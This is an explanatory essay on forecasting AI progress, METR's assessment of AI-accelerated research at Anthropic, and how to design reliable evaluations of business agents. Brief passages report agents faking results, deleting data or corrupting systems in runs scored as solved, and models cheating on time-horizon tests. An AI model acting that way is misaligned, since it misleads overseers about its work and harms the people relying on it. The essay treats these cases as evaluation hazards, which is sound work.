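People who extrapolate a trend also have to decide whether its cause will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months and described three possibilities: models could saturate the benchmarks without becoming AGI, progress could slow in 2026 or 2027, or AGI could arrive in the late 2020s. The post expected a slowdown because companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they used for reinforcement learning and could not keep doing so for much longer. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but it doesn't rule out saturation without AGI.

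Revenue is an alternative measure for people who distrust benchmarks, but totals across companies can mislead too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If two such companies started with 80 and 20 units of revenue and grew 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, respectively, their combined revenue would grow 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate had changed.

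Forecasters have hardly any trend to extrapolate for long-run operation. They would need results from several generations of models on the same test, with the same harness and rules. The vending simulations' customers, suppliers and scoring have changed between versions, so a higher balance in a later version may not mean a better agent.

They would also need many more runs. Suppose one model keeps a simulated business solvent in 60% of runs and its successor does so in 80%. With five runs each, there is a 36% chance that the successor will tie or do worse. A tester would need about 80 runs of each model to detect the improvement reliably. Trials with real customers are even slower, and the company may have replaced the model by the end of a six-month trial. Today's forecasts of when an agent will be able to run a business for years rely mostly on judgment.

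### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these extrapolations would predict dates that are too late if AI were speeding up its own development. METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal test scores, training data and about 15 interviews with staff. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

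The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

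The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only uncertainty in each model's score, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well.

The comparison period also matters. Suppose an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19. If the older tests missed some of the earlier progress, and the true rate was 13 points, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR got a factor of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One explanation is that the tests had understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, and another is that Anthropic had tuned its models to benchmarks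 less than its rivals had.

Ord reached 1.4 with a different argument. As Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast explains, he argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump. If so, part of the line's extra steepness comes from a jump that won't repeat every year. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

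Outside readers are in a poor position to judge the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. His reason may be sound, but the hidden evidence is still hard to weigh. The public evidence is stronger for some acceleration than for a doubling.

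The difference matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy treats two years of progress in one as a threshold, and people may disagree about when the company crosses it. In August the company said it had not reached a factor of two. METR calculated that one of the company's private indicators came to 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it has crossed the threshold.

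### More spending or better tools?

METR guessed, again with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has gone from 1 to 2, it would now be 1.2 without AI's contribution. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a rival explanation. According to Naam, they find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR said it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

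Rodriguez says that a hiring spree or a large amount of new data might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This is less convincing for hiring, since new researchers keep contributing after their first month. Increased spending and AI's contribution also overlap as explanations. If Anthropic pays for more computing so that its researchers can run more Claude agents, an economist may count the money as an input while METR counts the result as a contribution from AI. Giving some research teams more agents and others an equal amount of money to spend on anything else would help separate the two.

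Staff impressions are of little help here. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company.

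### Can AI speed up research without sustained agency?

The choice of measure can apparently change forecasts, at least up to a point. METR found that Anthropic's AI mostly assisted people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers reported early signs of such contributions. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's own figures. In August, AI collaborated with people or led the task under supervision in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development, but it led only 26%.

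*METR Time Horizons* guessed that horizons of about six months would probably be enough to double the pace of a company's research. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company's pace doubled when horizons were closer to a working week. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

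Suppose a research project takes ten days, with six spent writing code and running experiments and four spent deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents cut the six days to one, the project takes five days, even though no agent has worked for more than a day or chosen a research direction.

Kwa (2026) made a more careful version of this argument, starting from a report that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output would rise by less than eightfold. He calculated that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and a researcher's output is not the same as the pace at which models improve.

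In the ten-day example, even instant coding and experiments would leave the four days of decisions, so research could go at most two and a half times as fast. Making experiments easier to run may raise this limit a little. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people had found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. For a much larger speedup, agents would also have to make the decisions and pursue a research direction long enough to find out whether it was good.

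## How should an assessment be designed?

A forecaster can wait a few years to find out who was right, but someone who is about to give an agent a budget has to judge it beforehand. Starting with a popular benchmark is tempting, but its designers probably had a different question in mind. It is safer to work in this order:

1. Write down the decision that the results will settle.
2. Name the ability that the decision depends on.
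3. Choose tasks that require that ability.
4. Fix the harness and the budget.
5. Choose whom, or what, to compare the agent with.
6. Set the rules for human help and cheating.
7. Run the tests.
8. Report a profile, with a separate result for each ability that matters.

### From a decision to an ability

A furniture maker with 12 employees spends $50,000 a month on timber, fittings and varnish, and its owner is considering letting an agent run the purchasing for a quarter. "May it order materials and pay suppliers for 13 weeks, with the bookkeeper checking its work every Friday?" is a better question than "Is it good at purchasing?", which is too vague to test. The better question states what the agent may do, for how long, and who checks its work.

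The decision also determines how to summarise repeated runs. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard estimates for an agent that succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

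An agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten has a pass@3 of 100% and a pass^3 of 47%. Someone worried that a model could carry out an attack should look at the first figure, since one success may be enough, but the furniture maker needs the second. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of healthcare administration, also measures reliability with pass^3, because such work has to succeed in every case.

A single purchasing request may require an agent to understand the task, gather information, plan, use tools and keep track of the current state, according to *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on training general-purpose agents. Purchasing over a whole quarter also requires recovering from mistakes and staying solvent.

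### Does the test measure that ability?

Construct validity is a common weakness of published tests. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, so newer tests of agents may be better or worse.

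One benchmark Bean and colleagues examine is GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A model has to read the problem, reason about it and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of the three. They suggest letting models answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that a multiplication error doesn't count as bad reasoning. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but want more clarity when people use it to draw conclusions about logical reasoning in general.

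A purchasing test can go wrong in the same way. If a supplier's website blocks the agent, a failed order is weak evidence about its judgment. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of an ability separately, sampling tasks deliberately, keeping some of them secret and analysing the errors. The furniture maker's tester should therefore draw purchases from every month of the past year, including the month when timber prices jumped, rather than take the 50 easiest to find.

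Testers should also check whether tests of the same thing agree. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on dozens of benchmarks. Accuracy rankings on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other tests of bias. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than whether they covered the same subject. A tester who uses an AI judge to score recovery from mistakes should therefore have people score some of the same runs.

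### Matching abilities to demands

Even a valid test gives only an average, which doesn't show which tasks the agent will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a task is and how much of it there is. A language model grades each task's demands using written rubrics, starting from 0 for no demand.

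A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, measured on tasks whose other demands are no higher. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a task that demands 4, however much it knows. The model's ability profile therefore predicts the failure and gives a reason for it.

Zhou and colleagues graded the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, ran 15 models on the questions, and trained a simple statistical program to predict each model's successes from those demands. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

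| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 |
| Using only the model's average score | 0.5 |

The last row is necessarily low, because an average assigns every question the same chance of success. Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. It matched the profiles on familiar tasks but did worse on new ones, at 0.79. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the published research, reports that predictions for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were roughly 88% accurate on new tasks. The 2025 paper gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for those two models on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones, so the 88% may not be the share of predictions that were right.

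Few of the tasks were agent-like, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so these results don't support predictions about how a system would handle three months of purchasing work. Their scales also treat the amount of work in a task as a complication to separate from ability. That is reasonable for a question that bundles ten additions, but in long tasks the chance of making an error along the way is much of what a tester wants to know.

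Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, apply the idea to jobs. They asked 410 employees in six fields how important each of 18 abilities was to their work, and matched the answers to the profiles of six AI systems. Employees can judge their own work better than they can judge an unfamiliar AI system, and their answers don't go out of date with each new model. But the result is a weighted match with no minimum requirements, so a system could look suitable while lacking an essential ability. Prunty and colleagues offer the method as a way to choose what to try out, not as a replacement for a trial.

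### Rules to fix before the first run

The tester should use the harness that the firm will use, since Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses. The firm can sometimes narrow the choice without testing every combination. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, gave each model and each harness its own ability score on coding tasks and added the two. The combined score predicted success with an AUROC of about 0.93 for new pairings of a familiar model with a familiar harness. On new benchmarks the best figures were only 0.70 and 0.74, and the owner's purchasing is closer to a new benchmark than to a new pairing.

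The budget should cover time, computing and human attention. *CHI-Bench* capped each task at 30 minutes. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.7 finished 99% of the time within about half that limit, so the cap should rarely decide a result for a model of similar speed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the total cost, including failed attempts, repairs and human review time, by the number of successes. If ten runs cost $100 each in computing and $150 each in checking, and eight succeed, each success costs about $313.

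The obvious baseline for the agent is the clerk who does the purchasing now, given the same information. A simple program that reorders stock when it falls to a fixed level is also a useful baseline, because such a program beat four of the five agents in AutoVend.

The agent should be allowed to ask sensible questions without losing marks, but the tester should record how much staff time the answers take. The tester should also decide how to score cheating before anyone sees the results, since METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating. If the results will be used to decide whether to rely on the agent, cheating should count as failure.

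Someone also has to read the logs, including those of successful runs. Drawing on earlier research, Lassiter and Bent note that agent evaluations seldom detect or penalise shortcuts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science and classified 6,967 mistakes. Agents rarely caught their own first mistake, and in some runs that the tests scored as solved, the agent had deleted data, corrupted systems or faked the result.

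### How many clean runs are enough?

If an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, its chance of getting through $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$. For a long series of runs the answer is close to

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95% upper bound. For short series the exact values are a little lower than the formula gives:

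| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Showing that an agent fails in less than 1% of months therefore takes about 300 month-long runs without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 470. Doing 300 runs one after another would take 25 years. Thirty copies running in parallel would need ten months, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. The simulated business tests described earlier used three to six runs per model, so a model that never failed in them could still fail often.

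Longer runs don't reduce the total testing time. If the failure rate is constant, 1% a month is about 3% a quarter, and showing that takes 100 quarters without a failure, or the same 300 months. Shorter runs are cheaper, but extrapolating from them can overestimate or underestimate success on longer tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of several lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded at 76% of the short tasks. If errors are independent, that implies 33% at four times the length, but its actual rate was only 22%. The average for all ten models also started at 76% but fell only to 51%.

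### Cheaper evidence about rare failures

Few firms could afford 300 runs, so a tester has to learn more from each run. Every way of doing this replaces some of the missing runs with an assumption.

One method is to save a run partway through, with the agent's notes, messages and bank balance, and restart it many times. Suppose that cash runs short in one quarter out of 20. Thirty restarts from such shortages without a failure would put the failure rate in a shortage below about 10%, so failures of this kind would occur in less than 0.5% of quarters. Establishing the same bound by running whole quarters would take about 600 runs. The reduction in runs depends on the estimate of one in 20, and on the saved states being like those the agent would reach on its own. Thirty restarts from the same afternoon also provide little evidence about other shortages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026),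 which studies statistical bounds on agents' success at multistep tasks, warns that its bounds hold only under assumptions that audits don't test.

Faults are often too rare to wait for. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which models' tools failed at random. At failure rates of one in 1,000 or less, no failures occurred in 90 batches of 50 trials. A tester can instead cause faults deliberately, for example by sending a duplicate invoice. This measures how well the agent copes with a fault, but not how often the fault happens, and it covers only the faults the tester thought of. An agent that meets five frauds in a week may also become more suspicious than one that meets its first in the third month.

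A simulator can skip days on which nothing happens, so that a simulated quarter takes a few hours to run. This works if failures depend on the agent's decisions and not on how much time has passed. It would miss a password that expires after 60 days, or a price list that slowly goes out of date, unless the tester built them in.

Monitoring an agent after release has the advantage of covering real work. A hundred firms using the agent for a quarter would supply 300 months of experience. But someone has to notice each failure while there is still time to repair the damage, and the agent has to stay the same throughout. The firms also aren't independent, since one bad update could cause the same failure in all of them.

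### The furniture maker's results

After 20 simulated quarters and two sets of staged tests, the report to the owner might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Agent | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning:** problems such as choosing suppliers for a deadline | 57 of 60 right | 52 of 60 right |
| **Execution:** orders with the right item, quantity and price | 98.8% | 98.1% in last year's records |
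| **Recovery:** staged faults such as short deliveries | 38 of 40 repaired, 4 of them with help | 36 of 40 repaired |
| **Solvency:** quarters with every bill paid | 20 of 20, lowest balance $6,000 | 4 of 4 last year, lowest balance $11,000 |
| **Payments:** staged emails asking for money to go to a new bank account | 39 of 40 handled safely, 1 paid without checking | 10 of 10 handled safely |

The agent is at least as good as the clerk at most of this work. It stayed solvent in all 20 quarters, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of 14% a quarter. A full report would also give the largest fall in cash during each run, which neither survival nor the final balance shows.

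An assessment should also show how much the runs differed. In Cheng and colleagues' harder vending test, GLM 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 both completed all five of their runs. Their average profits were nearly the same, at $2,884 for GLM and $2,834 for Opus, but the 95% confidence interval was much wider for Opus ($824 to $4,844) than for GLM ($2,436 to $3,332). An owner comparing only the averages would miss this difference.

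The payment to an unchecked account should block approval by itself. The firm's largest timber invoice is $30,000 and its cash reserve is $25,000, so one fraudulent email at the wrong moment could close the business. A late order sets the firm back a few days, but it may never recover money sent to a thief. The tester should write down this condition before the first run, because an owner who has just read four good results will be tempted to excuse a bad fifth one.

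The bank should refuse payments to any new account until the bookkeeper approves it. This would be better than telling the agent to be more careful and repeating the test, because even if the agent handled all 40 emails safely the second time, its failure rate could still be as high as 7%. The owner would be approving the agent together with this restriction, so the tester should rerun some of the quarters to check that orders don't stall while the agent waits for the bookkeeper.

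### One score or a profile?

A profile costs much more than a single score, since the owner can use a published index for free. The furniture maker's tests would cost $3,800 if each simulated quarter costs $150 and each of the 80 staged faults and emails costs $10, and 60 hours of checking at $50 an hour would add $3,000. A general benchmark costs even more. *CHI-Bench* runs 75 tasks three times on each of 30 combinations of model and harness, for a total of 6,750 trials.

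Splitting the results into groups also makes each group's score less certain. If a model gets 80% on 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If the tester splits those tasks into five groups of 20, the margin for each group is about 18 points. With many separate results, some will look impressive by luck, and a seller can choose to advertise those.

There is evidence that separate scores sometimes add little. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings on reasoning tests matched their rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched across different reasoning tests. They could also predict individual answers almost as well from one underlying ability as from two. A buyer comparing 30 models for general use may therefore lose little by looking at a single score, which everyone can also follow over time.

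But all the tests in that comparison were single exchanges, so they didn't test recovery during long runs or include budgets that could run out. Desai and colleagues also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which can make scores on any two tests correlate. Their findings support combining reasoning with knowledge more than they support combining either with solvency.

A single score is useful for choosing two or three candidates, so that the firm pays to profile only those, but it is a bad basis for the final decision. Averaging the five rows in the furniture maker's table would give the agent about 97%, and the payment that should block approval lowers that average by only half a point.
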